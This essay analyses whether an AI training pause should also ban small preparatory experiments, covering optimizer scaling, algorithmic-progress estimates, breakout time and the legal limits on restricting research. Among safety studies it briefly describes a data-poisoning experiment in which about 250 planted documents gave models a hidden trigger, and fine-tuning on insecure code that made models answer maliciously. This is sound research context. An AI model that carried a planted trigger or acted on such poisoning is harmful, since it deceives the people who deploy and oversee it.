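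This sorting is unreliable, though. Sanderson and colleagues class mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token, as compute-dependent, with a gain of about 7×. Gundlach and colleagues treat the same technique as a constant 2× gain that doesn't depend on compute. If specialists can't agree on how to classify a well-known method, a developer is unlikely to be able to classify a new one without testing it at several sizes.

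### When a small gain disappears

A method can also become less useful at larger scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten rival optimizers, including several that their inventors had described as twice as fast. The researchers trained models of about 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, using between one and eight times the usual amount of data for each size. They measured each rival's speedup by working out how much data AdamW would have needed to reach the same final loss.

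Much of the claimed advantage came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Many earlier studies borrowed AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe, and changing just the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. When Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer with equal care, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best were only about 1.1 times as fast and no longer improved scores on standard tests.

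The rankings also changed with the amount of data, and sometimes during a single run, so an optimizer could lead for most of the training and lose at the end. The largest of these runs took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, so exposing the false promises took little compute. It required patient tuning, which an inventor keen to publish has little reason to do.

Muon was one of the fastest optimizers in the study. Wen and colleagues fitted curves for Muon and AdamW to the results of 16 runs, and the curves predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. By then the Chinese company Moonshot AI had already used a version of Muon to train a model with a trillion parameters.

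### Muon, from small tests to a trillion parameters

Keller Jordan and collaborators introduced Muon in 2024. A layer's weights form a matrix, or grid of numbers. AdamW adjusts each number separately, while Muon adjusts the matrix as a whole. Each adjustment to the matrix combines several directions, each with its own strength, and in ordinary training a few strong directions tend to dominate. Muon keeps the directions but makes their strengths nearly equal, so the model also learns from the weak ones.

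An exact calculation would be slow, so Muon applies a short formula to the matrix five times. The effect on each strength x is

x → 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

After five rounds, a strength of 1 has become 0.70 and a strength of 0.1 has become 0.71. A tenfold difference has almost vanished.

The first tests of Muon were very small. According to PyTorch, a software library for training models, training with Muon was 35% faster than with AdamW in the NanoGPT speedruns, a contest to train a small model to a fixed standard in the least time. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with Muon matched the largest GPT-2 model about 25% faster than one trained with AdamW.

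*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., 2025) reports that Muon's advantage faded when researchers at Moonshot trained larger models on more data. They made three changes.

The weights had been growing throughout training, until they and the layers' outputs became too large for the chips' 16-bit numbers to represent precisely. Liu and colleagues added weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They tested it by training a model with 800 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, about five times the usual amount of data. The original Muon learned faster than AdamW at first and then lost ground, so a short test would have missed the problem. Muon with weight decay finished ahead of both.

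Liu and colleagues also found that the size of Muon's adjustments depended on the shape of the matrix. For a matrix whose longer side is *n*, the typical adjustment to a weight is 1/√n, which is 1/32 for a side of 1,024 and 1/128 for a side of 16,384, so large layers learn too slowly. They multiplied each adjustment by √n, and then by 0.2 to bring it in line with AdamW's. A developer could then reuse settings already tuned for AdamW.

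The last change was to the software. The ZeRO method of splitting data among chips suits AdamW because AdamW adjusts each weight independently, but Muon needs the whole matrix at once. Liu and colleagues wrote a version of Muon in which each chip gathers the complete matrix, calculates the adjustment, and keeps only its own share of the result.

They estimated that, with these changes, Muon needed about 52% of the FLOP that AdamW would use to reach the same performance. They used Muon to train Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight is a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for any one token.

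Moonshot needed another fix for unstable training when it moved on to *Kimi K2*, which has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. It added a technique called QK-clip. When the scores that determine how strongly tokens attend to one another grow too large, QK-clip scales down the weights that produce them. Moonshot then trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in the loss.

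Other developers later adopted Muon. DeepSeek-V4 uses it with a scaling factor of 0.18 instead of 0.2, according to *MeqMuon* (2026). PyTorch lists Z.ai's GLM-4.5 and 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 among the models trained with Muon.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) suggests why Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters. Muon and its relatives keep their advantage as models grow if the developer rescales the learning rate and weight decay correctly, and can lose it otherwise. Wen and colleagues tuned thoroughly up to 520 million parameters and then extrapolated the settings to 1.2 billion. They checked the extrapolation with a full sweep for AdamW but not for Muon, so poorly chosen settings could explain some of the decline in Muon's advantage.

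Several companies have adopted Muon, which is good evidence that it still helps at large scale but doesn't establish how much. The 52% figure comes from much smaller runs, and nobody trains a trillion-parameter model twice to compare optimizers. Companies would have reason to use Muon even if it saved only 10% on a run that costs tens of millions of dollars.

By the rule of thumb, counting only active parameters, the weight-decay test took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, Moonlight 10²³, and Kimi K2 3 × 10²⁴. A pause with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have permitted all three, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. A threshold of 10²⁴ would have stopped only Kimi K2. Developers would already have had the optimizer, the two corrections to its arithmetic and the software, but not the final proof that the optimizer stayed stable.

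### Whether chips or researchers are scarcer

Permitting small experiments matters more if a developer can make up for missing computation with more or better researchers. Scher writes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of computation limits frontier research. He cites Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google, who said in an interview that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly, so finding the good ones takes larger experiments.

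Economists approach the problem with a formula for combining two inputs. Let K be the computation available for research and L the labour. If the two matter equally at the start, research output is

Y = (½Kᵖ + ½Lᵖ)^(1/p)

where p measures how well one can replace the other. When p is close to 1 they are nearly interchangeable. When it is well below 0, extra labour soon becomes useless because everyone is waiting for chips. The table holds computation fixed and multiplies labour.

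| p | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 times | 266 times |
| −0.2 | 2.8 times | 10 times |
| −1 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |

The rows differ by a factor of about two with ten times the labour, and by a factor of more than a hundred with a thousand times the labour, which copies of an AI researcher might supply. No past research team has had its labour multiplied a thousandfold, so their records contain little information about what would happen.

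In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily labour can replace computation in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, which measured computation in the ordinary way, labour could replace it easily, but in another, which measured it by how many experiments near the size of a frontier model a company could run, labour could hardly replace it at all. Which result is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

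Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, argued the same year that scarce computation probably wouldn't prevent a rapid acceleration, at least in its early stages. He reasoned that better researchers would choose better experiments and stop bad ones sooner, and that more efficient methods would reduce the computation each experiment needs. He also noted that algorithmic progress hasn't obviously slowed, even though frontier runs have grown so fast that companies can run fewer experiments near that size than they once could.

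The Muon case partly supports each side. Small runs were enough to find the method and most of its faults, but Moonshot had to keep repairing it as the runs grew. If useful experiments must be, say, a hundredth the size of the largest run, then a pause that stops the largest run from growing would also stop the required experiment size from growing. A company that kept buying chips could run more of these experiments every year, and could also use the chips freed by cancelling its frontier run.

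### AI agents as experimenters

In the 52 days that the large run would have taken, the 20,000 H100s in the earlier example could run 360,000 small tests of 10²⁰ FLOP, enough to test 180,000 ideas twice each. To keep up, each of a thousand researchers would have to think up and program more than three ideas a day and interpret the results. People couldn't sustain that, so they would leave most of the chips idle or use them for larger tests. AI agents that can write training code and read the results could use all the chips for small tests. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any international agreement takes effect.

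Some automated discoveries have already carried over to large models. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models repeatedly rewrite a program and automatic tests score each version. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that the system had sped up one of the basic calculations in training Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The new program performs the same mathematics as the old one, so using it at a larger scale could change how much time it saved but couldn't make the model worse.

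Changes to the training recipe carry more risk. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a program that lets an AI agent experiment with the code for training a small language model. The agent edits the code, trains the model for five minutes on one chip, and keeps the edit if the loss falls. He reported that in about two days an agent found some 20 improvements, all of which also worked on a model with twice as many layers. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to match GPT-2's performance on eight H100s from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

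This result is encouraging for automated research, but it is a modest test of whether gains transfer to larger models, because the larger model took only about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, or 1/500,000 of a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The 11% gain may also be partly due to how much tuning the code still needed, as with the optimizers that beat a badly tuned AdamW.

More testing produces more false alarms. If one useless idea in a thousand looks good by luck, 180,000 tests will produce about 180 false alarms, along with ideas that do help small models but fail on large ones. Repeating the small tests takes little compute and removes the lucky results, but only larger runs can remove the ideas that fail at scale. Agents would therefore make the medium-sized runs at the top of the ladder more valuable, because those runs would determine which of the many candidates went into the next frontier model. A threshold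 of 10²⁵ FLOP would still allow nearly all of those runs, while a threshold of 10²² would leave the agents without a good way to narrow down the candidates.

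## The argument that permitting preparation defeats a pause

A developer that finds a better method during a pause can save it for the first large run afterwards. If developers save up enough of them, the pause may only postpone a sudden advance. People who would stop small experiments along with large runs argue roughly as follows:

1. Small experiments keep improving AI methods.
2. The improvements carry over to large training runs.
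3. They accumulate while the pause forbids large runs.
4. So the first large run after the pause, or the first by someone who breaks it, jumps further than it would have if the small experiments had stopped too.
5. So a pause that permits small experiments buys less safety than its length suggests.

The history of published methods supports the argument's starting point, since a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have permitted the experiments behind every method that Barnett examined. But researchers did that work when a success could go straight into a product. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects methods to improve more slowly if a pause reduces both the total work on capabilities and the computation available for experiments. A rule against large runs may reduce neither, because cancelling a frontier run frees its chips for experiments, and a company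 that expects the pause to end has a strong reason to keep its researchers working on the next model.

It is less certain that the improvements carry over, because many changes that help small models work less well in large ones. Some changes also help large models but not small ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of training models to reason, which would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2 but became very important for later models. A developer would therefore end a pause with a list of candidate improvements, some of them worthless. It could sort them with a scaling ladder and a medium-sized trial, which would delay the jump by weeks or months but not prevent it.

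Some of the progress would appear during the pause, because better methods also improve the models developers may still train. This would make the jump when the pause ends less surprising, but it would bring dangerous capabilities closer while the pause is still in force. The gains also overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found, so a long list of saved improvements would add less than its length suggests.

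### How far the first run would jump

Suppose methods normally improve by a factor of r each year, and a share s of that progress continues during a pause of T years. Then

stored progress = r^(sT)

The share is again on a logarithmic scale, so half of a threefold yearly gain is a gain of about 1.73, since two of those multiplied together make three. With r = 3 and a two-year pause, the formula gives:

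| Share of progress that continues (s) | Stored progress after two years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9-fold |
| 0.5 | 3-fold |
| 0.1 | about 1.25-fold |

With ninefold stored progress, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP after the pause produces a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ before it.

The exponent, sT, is the number of years of normal progress that researchers make during the pause. If the pause lasts two years and s is 0.5, they make one year of progress. The first large run after the pause uses that progress, but methods remain one year behind where they would have been without a pause. If s is 1, methods end up exactly where they would have been, though the world has still gained two years in which nobody had the larger models.

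Developers could accumulate chips during a pause as well as better methods. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If developers kept adding chips at that pace through a two-year pause, the first run afterwards could use 25 times as much computation. Combined with methods nine times better, that would be a 225-fold increase. If stopping preparation meant that methods became only 1.25 times better, the increase would be about 31-fold, which is a seventh as large but still substantial. Chip purchases would probably slow if nobody could use the chips for frontier training, but negotiators who want a pause to prevent a jump would be unwise to rely on that.

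### How fast methods improve

The figure of 3× a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covered pre-training from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares it with Dario Amodei's guess of about 4× and an estimate of about 3× based on the falling price of running open models. At these rates, the computation needed for a given capability halves every six to eight months.

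Some later estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relates models' capabilities to their training computation and release dates, and estimates about 6× a year. Comparing only the models with the best methods at each date gives about 9×, with a range from 3× to 40×.

Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead tracks the least computation that any model had needed to reach each of several capability levels, and measures how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16× a year and a weighted average was about 60×. After considering other evidence, Scher estimated 20× for the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

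This rate describes catching up with a capability that somebody has already reached. Followers know that it is possible, and they can often train on the stronger model's output (distillation). The rate is therefore relevant to a violator trying to match an existing model cheaply. It would exaggerate the jump in the first run after a pause, because that run's developer would have no stronger model to copy.

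The estimate is also uncertain. Scher's rates for individual capability levels ranged from about 2× to about 30,000×, which a commenter took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The commenter added that later models are more likely to have been tuned to do well on benchmarks. The commenter also blamed two unusually inefficient models for the high result, but withdrew this objection after Scher removed both and still got a median of 16×. The two eventually agreed that 3× was too low for catching up, and the commenter's own forecast for one capability level implied about 13×.

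The Epoch AI essay, which represents only its author's views, gives a best guess of 10× a year for all kinds of training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The author acknowledges that the evidence is weak. For example, one of the author's own papers assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and Parker Whitfill showed that relaxing this assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth of the original estimate.

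At the low end, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and gets about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli gives most weight to efficiency gains in running models rather than training them, because he is asking how much research AI systems could do on a fixed stock of chips.

| Estimate | Measures mainly | r | Two-year store if s = 1 | Two-year store if s = 0.1 |
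|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Running models | 2.5 | 6-fold | 1.2-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training | 3 | 9-fold | 1.25-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training | 6 | 36-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Epoch AI essay | All training | 10 | 100-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Scher | Catching up | 20 | 400-fold | 1.8-fold |

If a pause leaves research untouched, the disputed values of r imply jumps ranging from 6-fold to 400-fold. The disagreement would hardly matter if a ban held s down to 0.1.

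### How much would continue under a pause

The case for a low s rests on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. They attributed 88% of a decade's progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and a better balance of data and parameters. The benefits of both grew as training runs got larger, and a pause would stop runs from getting larger. If the next few years resembled the last decade, s would be about 0.12, and only a 1.3-fold gain would accumulate during a two-year pause at r = 3.

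The other 88% would come back as soon as large runs resumed, even if nobody had run an experiment in the meantime, because developers already have the Transformer. It therefore counts as part of the jump caused by chips, and a ban on small experiments wouldn't reduce it. The low figure would be badly wrong only if somebody discovered another advance as large as the Transformer during the pause.

Progress from better data suggests a higher s. The Epoch AI essay attributes much of the measured progress to filtering training text, choosing a better mixture of data, and using existing models to write new examples. A threshold on training runs restricts almost none of this. The essay also notes that capabilities rose over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by greater scale.

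However, some of the gains from data wouldn't help the first run after a pause. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it learned from and took 3% as much computation to train. Distillation can greatly reduce the computation needed to reproduce an existing model, but it does much less for a developer trying to surpass the best one.

The share s could even exceed 1 if AI systems took over the research, because methods might then improve faster during the pause than before it. With s at 1.5, even r = 3 would give a 27-fold store after two years. A threshold on training doesn't limit how many copies of a finished model a company runs as researchers. Tadepalli modelled this kind of acceleration with the number of chips and human researchers held constant, and it became self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations. He warns against treating the 49%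 as a probability. His model also leaves out any shortage of computation for experiments or training, which a pause would create.

Pairing the highest estimate of r with the highest estimate of s would be a mistake, because estimates of r are high partly because they include distillation and growth in scale, which a pause would weaken or stop. An r of 10 with an s of 0.4 gives the same sixfold store as an r of 2.5 with an s of 1. On the published evidence, a severalfold jump over two years seems more likely than a hundredfold one, unless AI systems speed up the research.

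### MIRI's reasons for restricting research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and restrict research that advances towards superintelligence (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Scher and colleagues call restricting research controversial and "normally a bad idea", but give three reasons for thinking a halt would fail without it.

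Methods steadily improve, so developers need less computation to reach a given capability. If the amount needed falls threefold each year, inspectors must watch clusters a third as large each year to catch the same models. A regulator can lower the threshold to keep up, but eventually the machines that need monitoring would include ordinary consumer computers. MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor those computers and thinks that nobody should.

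The draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running for a year can do about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the amount the draft forbids. If research continued freely at r = 3, methods would become five times as efficient in about 18 months, and such a cluster could then match a forbidden training run. With s at 0.1, this would take more than 14 years.

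MIRI also fears sudden advances. The draft uses an estimate that the Transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the usual rate. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation to 2023's scale is far higher, at 352×. Average rates already include past leaps of this kind, so adding the leaps to r would count them twice. But they do change the safety margin, because inspectors can plan for methods to improve threefold a year, while a single discovery could use up several years' margin before inspectors knew about it.

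The remaining reason is that somebody might find a way to build AI without deep learning, the family of methods behind all the models discussed so far. Scher and colleagues think a new approach would probably need far less computation, in which case no threshold would offer much protection. This is the most speculative of their reasons, and it supports a different rule from a ban on preparation. Someone pursuing a new approach isn't preparing for a large training run, so a ban on ablations and scaling ladders wouldn't cover their work. A ban broad enough to include it would have to cover research whose relevance to superintelligence nobody could yet judge.

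### Breakout time

Breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control, is the time an actor would need to build the forbidden system after deciding to break the pause. Other states have that long to notice and respond. Preparation shortens breakout time because better methods reduce the computation the forbidden run needs, and because the violator has already done the tuning and testing that would normally come first.

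Suppose the forbidden system would take 10²⁶ FLOP with the methods known when the pause began. The 20,000 H100s in the earlier example would need 145 days to train it. After two years of research at r = 3, the training time would be:

| Share of progress that continues (s) | Days to train the forbidden system |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 116 |
| 0.5 | 48 |
| 1 | 16 |

If inspectors visited monthly and governments took another month to agree on a response, the governments would have time to intervene in the first case. In the second, the violator would probably finish before they acted, and in the last, it might finish between two visits.

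Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty makes breakout time shorter than it could be, because it lets countries keep their AI chips. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might extend breakout time to a decade or more. They allow the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, and they rely on monitoring and the threat of enforcement to deter a breakout. This makes the research restrictions more important, because the hardware for a forbidden training run would already be in place.

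A weaker actor can also make up for a lack of chips with better methods. Carlsmith calculates that if the leader pauses and methods keep improving at the historical rate, an actor with a tenth of the leader's computation catches up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He assumes that the computation needed for a given capability halves every eight months. The study he relies on gives a range of 5 to 14 months, so the actor with a tenth could take anywhere from about 17 months to almost four years. If methods improved at only a tenth of the historical rate, Carlsmith's figure of just over two years would become 22 years.

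The violator can also use improvements that others make. If a pause permits small experiments and researchers publish the results, law-abiding laboratories help the violator prepare. Keeping the results secret would reduce this help, but the permitted research would then lose much of its value to everyone else.

### Resuming in steps

The argument so far assumes that developers go straight from the pause to the largest run they can manage. Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause after which the old race resumes. He would prefer continuing restrictions that require developers to show that each new level of AI is safe before they go on to the next.

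Stored progress is much less dangerous under such a system. Suppose the largest run before the pause used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and methods have since improved ninefold. A regulator could limit the first new runs to 10²⁵ FLOP, which should produce models about as capable as the one from that earlier run. It could then triple the limit twice, testing the models each time before going further. The regulator would need a reasonable estimate of the stored progress, which developers might prefer to hide, but testing models trained under the low initial limit would reveal much of it.

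This answers the worry about an orderly end to a pause, but not the worry that the pause will collapse or that somebody will break it. Carlsmith himself doubts that countries could sustain a pause for decades, given how many actors would have to comply and how easily a change of political leadership could lead a country to withdraw. He also points out that an international body approving new models might need to see how developers built them to judge whether they are safe, and that rivals could pass those methods to their own secret projects.

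Carlsmith estimates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. The lower figure reflects the yearly risk of some other catastrophe destroying civilisation, and the higher one is closer to the yearly risk that a living person dies. Safe superintelligence might reduce both risks. He expects the first few years of a pause to exceed this threshold, because safety researchers would take up the most promising work first. If a two-year pause cut the risk by 4 points and the jump at the end added 1 back, the net reduction would be 1.5 points a year, and the pause would still be worthwhile by his estimate. The numbered argument shows that preparation reduces the benefit of a pause. For preparation to defeat the pause, the jump would have to add at least as much risk as the extra time removed, and nobody has shown that it would.

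### How much work a ban would stop

A ban on preparation does little good if the work continues in secret. Scher thinks that criminalizing frontier AI research would greatly reduce it, because most people and companies obey the law, investors would withdraw, and the research would become disreputable. He informally estimates that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but he calls this speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the authorities will enforce the law.

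Scher's range describes research effort, so it can't be used directly as the value of s, which describes progress. Researchers working in parallel often duplicate one another's work, so losing half of them reduces discoveries by less than half. Tadepalli follows the usual practice in economics and makes the rate of progress proportional to effort raised to a power λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. A λ of 1 means no duplication, and lower values mean more. The table applies this formula to Scher's range, again with r = 3 and a two-year pause. The λ value of 0.5 is only an illustration.

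| Effort that remains | s and stored progress if λ = 1 | s and stored progress if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10, 1.25-fold | 0.32, 2-fold |
| 1% | 0.01, 1.02-fold | 0.10, 1.25-fold |

If researchers duplicate much of each other's work, a ban that removed nine-tenths of the effort could therefore still leave a third of normal progress. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Frontier companies have kept up the pace partly by expanding their research staff about 2.4-fold a year, so a permissive pause that only stopped this hiring would slow progress somewhat. After a ban, the few remaining researchers would still have plenty of easy ideas to find.

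The effort would also be unevenly spread. Worldwide effort could fall by 90% while one government's secret laboratory kept working at full strength. That laboratory would have to work without other people's publications and probably without large trials, but the worldwide average would be a poor guide to its progress.

Suppose a ban stops all research by honest developers, while a secret project continues at s = 0.3. After five years at r = 3, the project's methods are about five times better than anyone else's. If the pause had permitted open research at s = 0.5, everyone's methods would be about 16 times better than at the start, and the project would have no lead. So the ban slows the violator's progress but puts it ahead of everyone else. Carlsmith worries that governments will foresee this. If a government can't check whether its rivals are still doing research, it may assume that they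 are and secretly do the same.

Scher is more hopeful about bans within one country, since governments already forbid some kinds of dangerous research and serious enforcement is generally a strong deterrent. But he points out that once AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs only computation and no longer has to recruit human experts willing to risk prison. His estimate of 1% to 10% would then have little bearing on how much research continued.

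## The argument that forbidding small experiments costs too much

A ban on preparatory research would do harm even if everyone obeyed it. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" and say they are "not excited about the prospect". Critics object that a ban would stop safety research, restrict people who pose little danger, limit free inquiry, and burden those who comply more than those who don't. A narrower ban would address some of these objections much better than others.

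### Safety research that needs training runs

Many people want a pause to give safety research time to catch up. If safety researchers need to train models and a ban on small experiments stops them, the ban wastes the time the pause provides. Carlsmith calls research on real AI systems the key goal of restraint, especially if a pause can't last for decades.

Plenty of safety research involves no training. Researchers can test a finished model for dangerous abilities or study how its weights produce its answers. But they can't answer questions about the effects of training itself without training a model. Three studies from 2025 show how much computation this can take.

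Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models (that is, trained finished models a little further) on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The fine-tuned GPT-4o then gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code. The team repeated the experiment on an open model with 32 billion parameters. If the examples averaged 500 tokens, fine-tuning that model took about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or half an hour on one H100.

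Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to give a model a hidden trigger. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The largest run, on 260 billion tokens, took about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The team had to train models of several sizes to learn whether bigger ones are harder to poison.

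Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from a training set and pre-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The models resisted later attempts to teach them the removed material, even with 300 million tokens of it. Each full pre-training run used about 550 billion tokens and 2.3 × 10²² FLOP.

A pause with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would permit all this work. Scher and colleagues would allow runs without approval only below 10²² FLOP. The largest runs in the poisoning and filtering studies were about twice that size, so they would need approval, and inspectors would check that they used no new training methods. Both studies might well have passed, since they changed the data and trained in the standard way. A researcher who thought that only a new kind of training could make models trustworthy would have more trouble getting approval.

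How a rule counts fine-tuning can matter more than its threshold. Pistillo and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act adds together the computation used for pre-training and fine-tuning. Alibaba used more than 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train the open model in the insecure-code study. A ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP that used the EU's counting method would therefore forbid a half-hour experiment on a model that anyone can download.

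Some supporters of a ban doubt that this kind of research is worth protecting. Scher and colleagues think that making superintelligence safe is probably very difficult, and call relying on AI systems to do the research "an irresponsible gamble". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI would use a pause to increase human intelligence and leave the problem to the smarter people who result. Carlsmith replies that this would probably take more than a decade, and that even those people might eventually have to work on real AI systems. So the harm done by stopping safety experiments depends partly on how long a pause can last. If it collapses after four years, the smarter researchers won't exist yet, and a strict ban will have prevented four years of experiments.

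A narrower ban would avoid most of this loss. Exempting small training runs and fine-tuning would protect work like the insecure-code study, and a quick approval process could cover larger projects. The exemption would still be hard to apply to methods that make models both safer and more capable. It also wouldn't guarantee useful results, because small models may not behave like the systems people worry about. Betley and colleagues found the effect in several models, but it was strongest in GPT-4o and in the most capable of the open models they tried.

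### Universities, small companies and medicine

Few AI researchers work on frontier models. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 work at the leading companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. A ban defined by research subject would apply to all of them, although most could not afford a frontier training run and have no reason to want one.

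The draft treaty would substantially restrict AI research at universities. It would bar countries from assisting banned research by funding, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The restricted subjects include training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop, and the design of more efficient AI chips. A doctoral student looking for a better optimizer might have to choose another subject, even if every experiment could run on one chip.

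Scher and colleagues would permit and encourage research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, provided it doesn't advance general capabilities. They hope that damage outside AI will be negligible, but concede that the restrictions may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

It is hard to exempt only applied research, because applied researchers often invent general methods. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the Transformer and tested it mainly on translation between languages. An exemption for translation research could have let through one of the decade's most important advances, while a rule strict enough to stop it would have restricted people trying to build a better translator.

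Restrictions on small experiments could also affect medical research. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed a new architecture as well as new data. DeepMind trained it for about 11 days on 128 processor cores, which could have performed fewer than 10²² operations in that time even at top speed. A limit on the size of training runs would have allowed this, but a ban on new architectures might not have. Hospitals also use federated learning, in which each hospital trains a shared model on its own patients' records and passes on only the changes to the weights. The draft would restrict decentralized training methods that could help someone build superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and these might include a more efficient method for hospitals.

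Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, argue that temporarily limiting the automation of AI research need not slow innovation overall. They say people and chips could move to applied tools like AlphaFold, to safety research, or to defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Such a move would work only if the rules leave applied researchers free to develop the methods they need.

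Limiting the size of runs would spare most of these people, which is one reason Pistillo and colleagues favour a computation threshold. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the range Epoch AI used for GPT-4.5, a run of 10²² FLOP costs roughly $10,000 to $20,000. Many university projects would be smaller than that. However, MIRI's draft restricts research subjects as well as the size of runs, so a run small enough to need no approval could still be part of a banned project.

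A size limit can also affect the largest applied projects. The company EvolutionaryScale reported using slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train the largest version of ESM3, a model for designing proteins. That is just above the limit in the draft, so a similar project would need one of the draft's exemptions. Officials would then have to judge whether the project was safe, and a model that designs useful proteins may also help someone design harmful ones.

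### Free inquiry and the power to restrict it

A ban on research goes further than a limit on training runs because it restricts what people may find out and tell one another, not just what they do with large numbers of chips. In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to a pause partly on this ground, arguing that governments should regulate products but not research and development.

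In the United States, restrictions on publication would face a serious constitutional challenge. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider how Congress might restrict dangerous AI research. They are sympathetic to the idea, and Scher helped write MIRI's treaty. Yet they conclude that using a classification scheme to keep AI research secret would be a "classic prior restraint", a government ban on speech before publication. Courts presume such bans are unconstitutional.

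The standard comes from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. To justify such a ban, the government has to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

The closest precedent for secret AI research is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It made information about making and using nuclear weapons secret from the moment it was created, unless officials decided to release it. This rule, known as "born secret", applies even to someone who has never worked for the government or seen a classified document.

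The rule's main test in court came in 1979. *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from interviews and unclassified sources. A federal court blocked publication at the government's request. The judge, Robert Warren, accepted that the article wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. About six months later a newspaper published much the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court had ruled by then on whether the born-secret rule was constitutional, and the Supreme Court never has.

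Warren's reasoning resembles the case against preparatory research, since a better training method could help somebody build a dangerous AI system sooner, even though it doesn't produce one by itself. But the government would have a harder time with AI, because in 1979 it could point to bombs that had destroyed cities. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had caused no comparable destruction, and that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones. The cyberattacks by AI agents in 2026 would give the government more evidence about what finished models can do, but they would not show that publishing a better optimizer leads directly to disaster.

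It is less settled whether free-speech law protects running experiments than whether it protects publishing them. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption software. A district court agreed that the software was speech, but the dispute ended before it reached the Supreme Court. Mark and Scher infer that courts would probably protect training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss, but not a model's weights, which are instructions for a machine. They warn that if courts treat AI development as speech, an outright ban could come close to a classic prior restraint.

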